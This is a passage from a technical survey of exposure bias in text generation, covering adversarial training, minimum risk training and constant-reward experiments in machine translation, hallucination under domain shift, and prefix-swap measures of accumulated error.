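On news sentences, the ordinary GAN was again worse than teacher forcing, but the best ColdGANs beat teacher forcing over the entire quality-diversity curve, a possibility that Caccia and colleagues had left open. Both kinds of GAN trained on text they had generated, so training on self-generated prefixes was not enough to produce a gain, and whether it helped depended on the choice of samples.

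Reduced exposure bias may still explain part of the gain. The gain in question generation grew with the length of the reference question, which Scialom and colleagues read as a sign that ColdGANs mitigate exposure bias. High-probability samples also resemble the prefixes a model conditions on when it always picks its most probable word, as T5-small did in these two tests. The experiment can't separate the effect of training on those prefixes from the effect of a more reliable reward.

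### Adversarial training after 2020

Interest in text GANs declined as transformers, the architecture behind current language models, did well without them, according to *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022). The idea returned in late 2025 as a way for a small model to learn from a larger one whose text is available but whose probabilities are not. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed SeqGAN's training method, using one pass of teacher forcing and then GRPO on a discriminator's score. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and GPT-4o as the judge, a student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1 on chat prompts, compared with 50.6 after teacher forcing alone.

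Chi and colleagues cite reduced exposure bias as one benefit of training on the student's own text, but they also link the gain to concentrating on answers the student can produce. The GPT-4o score measures quality but not diversity, so the old objection to SeqGAN's evaluation still applies. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat the adversarial method in 15 of 16 comparisons without a discriminator. It collected the student's answers only once, before training, and taught the student to prefer the teacher's, so continually generating new rollouts was evidently not essential.

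*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the discriminator and its judgement as the only reward. On multiplying four-digit numbers, this reached 94.9% accuracy, about the same as training with an exact checker, while SFT reached 0.5%. But the SFT model trained only on answers, whereas the other models could write out their reasoning first. A product of two four-digit numbers has at most eight digits, which leaves little room for errors to compound, so the reasoning is a much more likely cause of the gap than exposure bias.

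## Reinforcement learning in machine translation: uninformative rewards and hallucinations

Adversarial training may have mostly sharpened text generators, and reinforcement learning may have done the same to translation systems. Its gains over a well-tuned teacher-forced model had already shrunk to about one BLEU point. One way to test this is to give every translation the same reward, so that the model still trains on its own output but gets no information about which outputs are better. Two groups ran this test and reached different conclusions. Other researchers looked for exposure bias in text unlike the training data, where translation models sometimes hallucinate, writing fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

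### Minimum risk training

Much of this work uses minimum risk training (MRT), which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted from older statistical systems. Let x be a source sentence, y\* its reference translation and Δ(y, y\*) a loss that is low when translation y is good, such as 1 minus its BLEU score. The risk is the model's expected loss over all possible translations:

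$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y,y^*).$$

That sum has far too many terms to compute, so the training program samples a small set S of candidate translations from the model and minimises

$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}(\theta)=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\Delta(y,y^*),\qquad Q(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'\in S}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^\alpha}.$$

Shen and colleagues give an example of three candidates with losses of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a risk of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers the risk to −0.83. The exponent α controls how much a candidate's probability affects its weight. At a common setting of 0.005, a candidate a thousand times as probable as another gets only 3.5% more weight.

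Differentiating the second formula gives

$$\nabla\tilde{\mathcal{R}}=\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\big[\Delta(y,y^*)-\bar\Delta\big]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the candidates' average loss, weighted by Q. Like GRPO, MRT therefore compares each candidate with the rest of its group. Shen and colleagues added the reference translation to the set, but later studies usually left it out, so that every prefix in the update is one the model wrote.

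MRT has a different optimum from expected reward, the objective it appears to approximate. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, prove this with a model that has one parameter θ and three possible outputs. The outputs have probabilities θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ², and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. Expected reward is highest at θ = 0.25, but MRT with two samples settles at about 0.295. The loss of reward is tiny in this case, and MRT has worked well in practice, but REINFORCE's guarantees can't explain that success because they don't apply to MRT.

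### How a constant reward sharpens a model

A constant reward has no effect in MRT, because every candidate's reward equals the group average. Choshen and colleagues therefore tested a constant reward with REINFORCE, which has no built-in comparison to an average.

Suppose the model samples token y and receives reward r. With a step of size η, REINFORCE changes the score $z_v$ of each token v, the number that goes into the softmax, by

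$$\eta\,r\,(\mathbb{1}[v=y]-p_v),$$

where $p_v$ is the token's probability and the first term in the brackets is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. If r is always 1, a token's score rises by η(1 − p_v) with probability p_v and falls by ηp_v with probability 1 − p_v. The average change is exactly zero.

The model never takes the average step, however. It takes a step towards whichever token it sampled. Take the earlier example, in which the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. One deliberately large step, with η = 1, has these possible results:

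| Sampled word | Chance | "Canberra" afterwards | "Sydney" afterwards | "Melbourne" afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| "Sydney" | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.08 |

Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one token has all of it. Here it starts at 0.90 and averages 0.81 after the step, although every word received the same reward. The most likely result is that the most probable word, "Canberra", becomes more probable. The next step then starts with its probability at 0.74, so it is likelier to be sampled again. Once a word has a probability of 0.99, sampling it hardly changes its score, so the model tends to stay there.

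Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. They had a program choose repeatedly between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, and added 1 to both rewards so that even the worse choice was reinforced. With a variant of policy gradient, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse option, and larger step sizes made this more common.

Step size matters even more when the reward is constant. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derive the change in entropy H from one small step:

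$$\Delta H\approx\eta A\Big[-p_y(H+\log p_y)+\sum_v p_v^2\,(H+\log p_v)\Big],$$

where A is the reward after subtracting any baseline. In the Australian example, the bracket is −0.13 for "Canberra", +0.19 for "Sydney" and +0.24 for "Melbourne". Weighted by the chance of sampling each word, these add up to zero. Under a constant reward, the average loss of entropy therefore comes only from the terms that the formula leaves out, which shrink roughly with the square of the step size. An informative reward upsets the balance. If the model's favourite tokens also earn more than the others, even small steps reduce entropy on average.

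Choshen and colleagues tested the effect of a constant reward on 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model. A single step lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

They then refined a full German–English system, rewarding each sampled token with the average BLEU score of 20 ways of completing the sentence. BLEU on news text rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. When they gave every token a reward of 1 instead, BLEU reached 30.72. Later work found similar results in reasoning models trained on random rewards. When they subtracted a baseline that made the expected reward zero, the system did not learn. This is surprising if the gains came from the information in the reward, because subtracting a baseline normally helps REINFORCE.

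The constant reward is also a useful control for exposure bias. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 amounts to teacher forcing on the model's own samples, where the model generated both the prefixes and the targets. After a mistake, this training reinforces the continuation the model would have generated anyway, so it can't teach recovery. If the model trained with BLEU as its reward had learned to recover from its mistakes, it should have scored more than 0.01 points higher than this control.

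Sharpening is an incomplete explanation. Lowering the temperature never changes which token is most probable, so this uniform sharpening could help only a search that compares whole sentences, such as beam search. Yet with either reward, the right token ranked first more often after training and second less often. It isn't obvious why a constant reward would make right tokens overtake wrong ones. Because different sentences share parameters, reinforcing a common and usually correct choice in one may make it more probable in others, but the experiment doesn't test this.

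### Constant and informative rewards in a new domain

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) objected that the first test had left the model little to learn because it refined the model on the kind of data it already knew. They ran one experiment of that kind, on German–English TED talks. In a second experiment, they took a model trained on the 2015 data from WMT, an annual translation competition, and adapted it to the talks. The scores below use beam search with five candidates, and the last two columns give the change in average probability in the second experiment.

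| Refinement | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Most probable token | Right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | – | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | +0.52 | −0.12 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Policy gradient with average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| MRT, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | +0.48 | +0.13 |

In the new domain, the reward clearly mattered. Training with a constant reward sharpened the model more than any other method but also made the right token less probable. Its BLEU score is the same as the starting model's, evidently because translation quality only fell during training, so the best checkpoint was the one before the first update. A learning rate ten times smaller avoided the damage but raised BLEU by only about 0.1 points.

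Both results make sense if sharpening helps only when a model's most probable output is usually right. That is the case on familiar text, where a little more confidence does no harm. In a new domain the most probable output is often wrong, and sharpening makes it even more probable.

The same-domain result is weaker evidence against Choshen and colleagues. In that experiment, the constant reward raised the probability of the most probable token by only 1% in relative terms, compared with 25% for ordinary policy gradient. This hardly sharpened the model, so the experiment can't show whether sharpening would have raised BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used a small learning rate there, and the effect of a constant reward shrinks quickly as the step size decreases. Their better evidence comes from sampling at a higher temperature. This cut the rise in the top token's probability from 25% to 17%,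 yet the BLEU score of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, was about the same (33.88 against 33.84).

Baselines also help explain the disagreement. Without one, policy gradient reinforces even poor translations, because BLEU is never negative. Subtracting the average reward added almost two points in the new domain.

None of this shows that exposure bias caused the gain. The models trained with a constant reward were trained on their own prefixes throughout and did not improve. Self-training, in which the model learned from its own translations of the talks, also stayed at 20.35. Ordinary teacher forcing on reference translations of the talks used no model-written prefixes and reached 29.38, higher than any of the reinforcement-learning methods. The model lacked information about the new domain. The reward supplied some of it, since BLEU compares each output with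 a reference, and training on the references themselves supplied more.

### How highly the right token must already rank

Even an informative reward can act only on tokens that the model samples. Choshen and colleagues simulated this with a single prediction over a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The right token received a reward of 2, the other tokens in the initial top ten received 1, and the rest received nothing. Within 100,000 updates, REINFORCE put the right token first only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, roughly the number in a real training run. MRT also succeeded when the right token started second, but had difficulty when it started third or lower.

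In the real translation system, the right token already ranked first in about two thirds of contexts. In the remaining third, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind would therefore probably correct near misses but not more serious errors. A model that has drifted into unfamiliar text likely needs its serious errors corrected, which weakens the case that this training teaches recovery.

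The simulation is somewhat pessimistic, because it has no baseline and rewards mediocre tokens whenever they come up. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that using a baseline, or sampling at a higher temperature, moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks in a real model. Vocabulary size also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022) compared vocabularies of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens with one of 1,000, translating four languages into English. MRT refinement added 0.17 to 0.60 BLEU points with the large vocabularies and 0.83 to 1.59 with the small one, where low-ranked tokens rose much more often. The small vocabulary still gave worse translations overall.

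Yehudai and colleagues attribute the larger gains to easier exploration. A small vocabulary also breaks words into more pieces, which lengthens the output and gives errors more steps over which to compound, so exposure bias could have contributed. Their second experiment favours the exploration explanation, though. They kept the large vocabulary but initialised the output layer with the word representations of BERT, a pretrained language model, so that learning about one word carried over to similar words. This also made reinforcement learning more effective, without changing the length of the output.

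### Hallucinations outside the training domain

The best evidence for exposure bias in translation comes from Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German–English systems on medical text from OPUS, a collection of translated documents, and fine-tuned them with minimum risk training (MRT), again on medical text only. MRT used four sampled candidates and BLEU as the reward. They tested the systems on more medical text and on laws, the Koran, film subtitles, and IT text such as software manuals. Two native German speakers judged the translations and counted one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

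| System | BLEU, medical | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| The same, then MRT | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| The same, then MRT | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

On medical text, MRT made no difference to BLEU, and only 1% or 2% of the teacher-forced systems' translations were hallucinations. In the other domains, MRT cut hallucinations by about a fifth. Much of this reduction would not have shown up in BLEU scores alone. In systems trained without MRT, label smoothing raised BLEU by 1.5 points but hardly reduced hallucinations.

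The examples look like text repeated from the training data. For a German sentence meaning "We found him", the teacher-forced system produced "Do not pass it", while the system refined with MRT produced "We have found it". The teacher-forced system translated a verse of the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a standard warning on medicine leaflets. The MRT system translated it as "Do not apply to dleugner", where the last word is a mangled copy of the German for "denier". The judges rated that version less fluent, and the definition counts only fluent outputs as hallucinations. Some of the measured reduction therefore comes from translations that became less fluent without becoming correct, although Wang and Sennrich reasonably prefer a failed attempt at translation to an invented sentence.

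They also tested how the model treats a wrong prefix. For each German sentence from a new domain, they took the reference translation and a distractor, a random English sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They fed each to the model token by token and recorded the probability it gave to the next token. A model that keeps translating should give the distractor's tokens low probabilities throughout, since they are unrelated to the German sentence.

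The teacher-forced model gave the reference clearly higher probabilities than the distractor only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally likely. So once the model had begun a medical sentence, the source had little influence on whether it finished one. MRT made both sentences more probable at later positions, but it raised the reference's probability more.

Errors would compound this way, which also suggests why the harm depends on the domain. On medical text, the model was similarly weak after a wrong start, but it rarely made one because it gave the first words of the right translation much higher probabilities than those of a distractor. On unfamiliar text, it was less certain of the first words, and the weakness mattered.

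The comparison is somewhat biased against the model because the distractors are medical sentences with familiar wording, while the references contain unfamiliar vocabulary. This difference could partly explain the similar probabilities, even if the model used the source properly. The distractors are also human-written, so the test measures how the model handles an unrelated prefix, not how much its own prefixes degrade its output.

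The results for beam search also fit this explanation. A wider beam keeps more improbable beginnings, and a hallucination that stays in the beam past the first few words can then score higher than the right translation. With label smoothing, widening the beam from 1 to 50 raised the share of hallucinations from 27% to 39% for the teacher-forced model and from 24% to 32% after MRT. MRT therefore reduced hallucinations by only three percentage points with a beam of 1, but by seven with a beam of 50. A good part of its benefit with wider beams may come from ranking complete translations better rather than from recovering after a bad start.

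### Model-written prefixes or the sentence-level reward

Minimum risk training (MRT) makes the model continue its own prefixes, but it also rewards whole sentences. A hallucinated candidate shares almost no word sequences with the reference, so it scores close to zero and MRT directly makes it less probable. Wang and Sennrich did not test model-written prefixes with a word-level loss, or human-written prefixes with BLEU as the reward, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the prefixes from that of the reward. Refinement used only medical text, so there were few hallucinations to penalise, although sampled candidates probably go wrong more often than beam search output. The improvement carried over to the Koran and film subtitles, which suggests that the model changed how it used the source in general.

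Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much a model's predictions depend on the source sentence and how much on the target prefix. Their method works backwards through the network from a predicted token and divides the credit for it among the source and prefix tokens. The shares always add up to 1, so a larger share for the source means a smaller one for the prefix. They trained English–French models and gave them prefixes from unrelated French sentences. Even one unrelated token sharply reduced the source's share in a teacher-forced model.

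Under such prefixes, the MRT model had the largest source share of all the models Voita and colleagues compared. This supports the idea that teacher forcing leaves a model too dependent on its prefix. But they also tried a much simpler method, replacing 10% of the target-side input tokens with random ones during teacher forcing. This raised the source share too, though less than MRT did, and required neither a sentence-level reward nor text generated by the model. Replacing tokens in the source sentence lowered the source share. The model apparently relies less on whichever input is unreliable during training.

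A model can therefore learn to use its source more without a reward, which supports the prefix as an explanation. But the prefixes don't have to be the model's own. Randomly damaged prefixes also made the model use its source more, much as random damage accounted for part of the gain from scheduled sampling in image captioning. More training data had the same effect, even with ordinary teacher forcing and undamaged prefixes, so overreliance on the prefix seems to result partly from too little data.

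Scheduled sampling is closer to the missing control because it trains on model-written prefixes with a word-level loss. Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, applied the same credit-dividing method to it. The source's share fell less along the output than it did with teacher forcing, and BLEU on German–English talks rose from 34.08 to 34.65. In Wang and Sennrich's experiments, MRT raised BLEU on the same data by a similar amount, from 34.7 to 35.2. On familiar text, then, training on model-written prefixes can improve BLEU about as much without a sentence-level reward as with one.

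The change makes the model worse at using a correct prefix, which confirms Huszár's suspicion that scheduled sampling teaches models to neglect their prefixes. When Korakakis and Vlachos supplied the true prefix at each step, the teacher-forced model scored 35.96, but the model trained with scheduled sampling dropped to 29.84. They argue that relying on the source is still sensible in translation, because the source stays correct even when the output goes wrong. Penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for true prefixes recovered some of the lost ability, giving 33.17 with true prefixes and 35.19 in normal use. They didn't count hallucinations in a new domain, so we don't know whether scheduled sampling would match MRT there.

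MRT may also reduce hallucinations with a different cause. In *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) worked with medical abstracts whose English versions often begin with a title in square brackets that is missing from the German. A model trained by teacher forcing on such pairs can learn to ignore part of the source. Given a bracketed title about sleep and strain at work, their model produced only "Zusammenfassung" ("summary"). After a form of MRT that scores groups of sentences together, it translated the title.

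Saunders and Byrne call this exposure bias, but the problem came from mismatched training pairs, which would mislead a model even at the first word, before there is any prefix. They show only two such translations, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, it makes a fall in hallucinations after MRT ambiguous, because MRT can apparently correct learned behavior that has nothing to do with conditioning on the model's own output.

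Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, write that translation systems built on large language models are more prone to hallucination than conventional ones. They ran one with 7 billion parameters on English news sentences, and an automatic detector found hallucination rates ranging from 0.01% into German to 0.46% into Chinese. These rates aren't comparable with the 33% that human judges found on unfamiliar text in 2020, because the domain, system and counting method all differ.

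Tang and colleagues collected a translation system's hallucinations, paired each with a better translation chosen from the system's other samples, and trained the system to prefer the better one. They mixed in earlier preference data to preserve general quality. Hallucinations fell by 96% on average, and by 89% in three target languages absent from the new pairs. One term of their loss makes the better translation more probable, and another increases its probability relative to the hallucinated one. The first term is ordinary teacher forcing on the model's own output, but they found the second crucial for making hallucinations less likely.

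## Measuring exposure bias by swapping the model's own prefix for real text

The translation and adversarial experiments looked for exposure bias in the effects of refinement. A more direct test, which needs no refinement, compares a finished teacher-forced model's continuations of real text with its continuations of its own text. If self-written prefixes do harm, the model should write better after real ones, and if errors compound, the difference should grow with the length of the prefix. He, Zhang and colleagues ran this test in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019) and published an extended version in 2021 as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*.

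The first step was to read some output from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model was given the opening of an article about Frank Headlam, an air force officer, followed by either 100 more tokens of the article or 100 tokens of the model's own writing. Neither kind of continuation was noticeably better than the other. After the real text, the model wrote that Headlam was captain of No. 4 Squadron, and after its own text, that he was chief flying instructor at "Moth City". Even when the words of the real text were put in random order, the model continued with a passable sentence saying that a wing commander replaced Headlam in October 1942.

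### A quality ratio and a distribution ratio

To put numbers on the comparison, He and colleagues took a 20-token prompt from a real article and added a prefix of l tokens, either from the article or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens. Their first measure, EB-M, compares the scores of these continuations:

$$\text{EB-M}(l)=\frac{\text{score after real prefixes}}{\text{score after the model's own prefixes}}.$$

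A ratio above 1 means that real prefixes help. The score can measure quality, as BLEU does with thousands of unseen passages as references, or diversity. Backward BLEU, a diversity measure, scores real text against the generated text, so it falls if the model leaves out much of what people write.

This measure doesn't check whether a continuation fits its prefix. It also underestimates the effect somewhat, because when the model continues real text, every token after the first also depends on the model's own output.

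The second measure, EB-C, avoids both problems by looking only at the next token. Let P be the true distribution, Q the model's, h a prefix of length l, and d a distance between two distributions. The average error on real prefixes and on the model's own is

$$D_{\text{real}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[d(Q(\cdot\mid h),P(\cdot\mid h))\big],\qquad D_{\text{own}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[d(Q(\cdot\mid h),P(\cdot\mid h))\big],$$

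and EB-C is $D_{\text{own}}/D_{\text{real}}$. One of the two distances they used is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two.

A toy example from the paper shows how the ratio can become large. Texts consist of two letters, each A or B, and all four combinations are equally common. A model writes A first with probability 0.9. After A, it writes another A with probability 0.9, and after B it chooses evenly. The true probability is always 0.5, so the total variation distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 after A and zero after B. Half of real texts begin with A, which makes $D_{\text{real}}$ 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Nine tenths of the model's texts do, which makes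 $D_{\text{own}}$ 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The ratio is 0.36/0.2 = 1.8. (The 2019 preprint misprints the probability of a second A as 0.5, which would make the distance after A zero. The 2021 version has 0.9.)

The difference between the two averages has a simple form:

$$D_{\text{own}}-D_{\text{real}}=\sum_h\,[Q(h)-P(h)]\;d(Q(\cdot\mid h),P(\cdot\mid h)).$$

The ratio therefore exceeds 1 only if the model tends to overproduce the prefixes that it continues badly. He et al. argue that teacher forcing is unlikely to create such a model. If a model predicts better after B than after A, B was probably more common in the training data, and the model should have learned to start with B more often. This argument is reasonable for two letters, but it has little bearing on a 100-token prefix written by a model. Such a prefix will almost never appear in the training data, so the model's accuracy after it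 depends on how well the model generalises.

### Results on a small Wikipedia model

The main model that He and colleagues trained was a Transformer-XL, a transformer designed for long contexts, with 16 layers and a hidden state of only 410 numbers. They trained it on half of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the other half for reference. The training half had about 50 million words, whereas current language models train on trillions.

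Calculating EB-C requires the true next-token distribution after text that only the model has written, which no collection of documents can supply. He et al. therefore treated a 16-layer model's distribution as the true one, sampled a training set from that model, and trained a 4-layer model on the samples. The smaller model fitted real Wikipedia text poorly, with a perplexity of 84 compared with 24 for the 16-layer model.

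The table gives the ratios from *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, averaged over ten runs. The last two rows compare real prefixes with the same kind of text in shuffled word order.

| Comparison with real prefixes | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own prefixes, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Own prefixes, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
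| Own prefixes, total variation | 1.005 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Own prefixes, Jensen–Shannon | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Shuffled prefixes, BLEU | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| Shuffled prefixes, Jensen–Shannon | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

Using the model's own prefixes instead of real text worsened its scores by 1% or 2% at most, and on most measures the gap did not grow with prefix length. Backward BLEU was a slight exception, as its ratio rose from 1.002 to 1.010. Results were similar when the model sampled only from its 40 most probable tokens.

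The BLEU ratios are weak evidence by themselves. Shuffling the prefix nearly doubled the error in the next-token distribution but changed BLEU by only 6% to 11%, so a much smaller rise in error would hardly affect BLEU. The distribution ratios are more convincing. With 20-token prefixes, the total variation distance was 0.293 after real text and 0.294 after the model's own. The small model misplaced 29% of its probability even after real text, and using its own prefix added only a tenth of a percentage point, so ordinary prediction errors were by far the larger problem.

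Crowd workers also found little difference between continuations of real text and continuations of the model's own text. They rated 250 continuations for each kind and length of prefix on a scale from 0 to 5, judging quality before they saw the prefix. With 60-token prefixes, quality averaged 3.61 after real text and 3.59 after the model's own. Across all lengths, the difference was about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the prefix. The consistency ratings slightly disadvantage the model's own prefixes, because worse text is harder to continue consistently. Neither difference clearly increased with prefix length.

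### Self-recovery and uncorrected mistakes

He and colleagues suggest that errors don't build up because language models have a capacity for self-recovery, returning to normal text after a damaged prefix. To test this, they shuffled the prefix or replaced 30% of its tokens at random, then let the model write for a while before measuring its output. The longer the model wrote before measurement, the smaller the harm on both the quality and distribution measures, whereas compounding errors should have made the harm grow.

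A model could pass this test by attending less to the damaged text as it recedes. It could also pass without correcting anything. Suppose it has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The distribution measure compares its next token with what the source of the training text would write after the same mistake. That source would often carry on describing Sydney, so a model that did the same would score perfectly. Self-recovery in this sense means returning to fluent, typical text, even if a false statement is left in place. A wrong step in a long calculation could make everything after it wrong without raising either ratio.

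*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* includes a small trial in translation, where the model can still rely on the source sentence when its prefix is bad. Given a German sentence meaning "so I went to the court" and the unrelated opening "the reasons for", the model wrote "the reasons for me to go to the court". After three random tokens, it recovered with "last year, i went to court". These are a few short examples from a familiar domain, so they don't contradict Wang and Sennrich's finding that a bad start can lead to a hallucination when the source is unfamiliar.

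He and colleagues acknowledge that their ratios are only proxies, since exposure bias has no agreed formal definition, and that the problem may be more serious in other tasks. They also warn against running the prefix swap with a single reference answer. If the reference reply to "what did you do yesterday?" is "I watched a movie", giving the model "I watched" reveals much of the answer. A model that begins "I went" and finishes with "to school" has replied just as well but gets a low score. Part of the apparent benefit of a real prefix would come from this hint.

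### GANs that removed the mismatch

A good score on these ratios doesn't mean that a model writes well. He et al. point out that a model would have no exposure bias if it ignored its prefix and drew words by their overall frequency. In a less extreme example, they trained small recurrent networks on text generated by a larger one, some by teacher forcing and others as GANs, and measured EB-C for each.

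Both GANs had lower ratios than teacher forcing. RankGAN, which starts with teacher forcing, stayed slightly above 1. Most of the ratios for ScratchGAN, which trains only on its own prefixes, were below 1, so it predicted better after its own text than after real text. Adversarial training can therefore remove exposure bias, but ScratchGAN's text was no better than the teacher-forced model's. This is direct evidence that refinement can remove the harm (statement 3 of the exposure-bias claim) without producing the gain in statement 4.

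A ratio below 1 may also mean that the model has become worse at continuing real prefixes, since this raises $D_{\text{real}}$, the denominator. ScratchGAN's poor perplexity makes this likely, and scheduled sampling had caused a similar loss in machine translation. Researchers need to report both errors as well as their ratio to show whether refinement has taught a model to handle its own prefixes.

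### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a measure from imitation learning. They treat the true distribution as an expert and add up the model's failures to match it along the whole output. The measure of failure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over the tokens that the expert would choose. The accumulated regret over l tokens is

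$$R(l)=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the text before token t, written by the model. Let ε(l) be the average divergence per token when the prefixes are real. Without exposure bias, the regret would be lε(l), so the excess accumulated error is

$$\text{ExAccErr}(l)=\frac{R(l)-l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}\times100\%.$$

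For example, if a model's divergence averages 0.5 per token on real text, it should total 50 over 100 tokens. If it totals 60 on the model's own text, the excess is 20%.

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, on WikiText-103. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let it generate up to 512 tokens. They used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on WikiText-103, as a stand-in for the expert. They also measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences that had already appeared in the same output.

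| How the model chose each token | Excess accumulated error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling from the top 100 tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling from the top 94% of probability | 49% | 22% |

The excess percentage rose almost linearly with length. Arora and colleagues describe the resulting growth in total error as near-quadratic and conclude that errors do accumulate. Total error does grow faster than length, but the excess after 500 tokens is only 25% to 70%, compared with nearly 50,000% in the worst case that imitation-learning theory allows. The effect is still substantial, because if the excess rises steadily to 39%, the error on the last tokens is about 78% higher than it would be on real prefixes.

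Perplexity would not reveal exposure bias, because it is computed on real text. Across output lengths, the log of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on real prefixes, but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own prefixes. A developer who monitors only perplexity could therefore miss a growing problem in generation.

The table also suggests that exposure bias does not come only from unlikely tokens. Always choosing the most probable token avoids them, yet it produced a much larger excess than sampling at a temperature of 1.2. In one output, GPT-2 kept repeating "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans." Each word is a probable choice, but the resulting prefix looks nothing like a Wikipedia article. Lowering the temperature may therefore increase exposure bias in long open-ended text. Reinforcement learning could have the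 same effect if it sharpens the model's distribution, unless training on the resulting prefixes counteracts it.

Arora and colleagues infer from the table that lower exposure bias leads to better text, since the choice of decoding method doesn't change the error on real prefixes. But decoding also affects repetition directly, and their quality measures count only repetition and variety, so a list of random words would score well. Causation could also run the other way, with repetition creating the strange prefixes on which error is high. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen identified mistakes that GPT-2 made before its text degenerated and examined the model's internal states. They concluded that exposure bias is probably part of the cause, alongside self-reinforcing degeneration.

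### Why the two studies disagree

Arora and colleagues criticise earlier measurements, including the prefix swap by He and colleagues, for relying on an informal definition. In fact the two measures are closely related. Writing $D_{\text{own}}(t)$ and $D_{\text{real}}(t)$ for the errors at token t, with KL divergence as the distance, gives

$$1+\frac{\text{ExAccErr}(l)}{100\%}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} D_{\text{own}}(t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{l} D_{\text{real}}(t)}.$$

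This is a weighted average of EB-C over the output. He and colleagues measured the error at one position, while Arora and colleagues summed it over all positions. Summing can't turn a ratio of 1.01 into one of 1.39, so something else must explain the difference.

The decoding method explains some of the difference. The largest excesses come from beam search and from always choosing the most probable token, whereas He and colleagues mainly used ordinary sampling. But Arora and colleagues still found an excess of 39% with ordinary sampling.

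Their outputs were also about five times as long as the longest prefixes in the earlier study, but length explains only part of the difference in results. If the excess grew linearly to 39% at around 500 tokens, it would be about 8% at 100 tokens. The error at the 100th token would then be about 16% above its level on real text, whereas He and colleagues found 1% or less.

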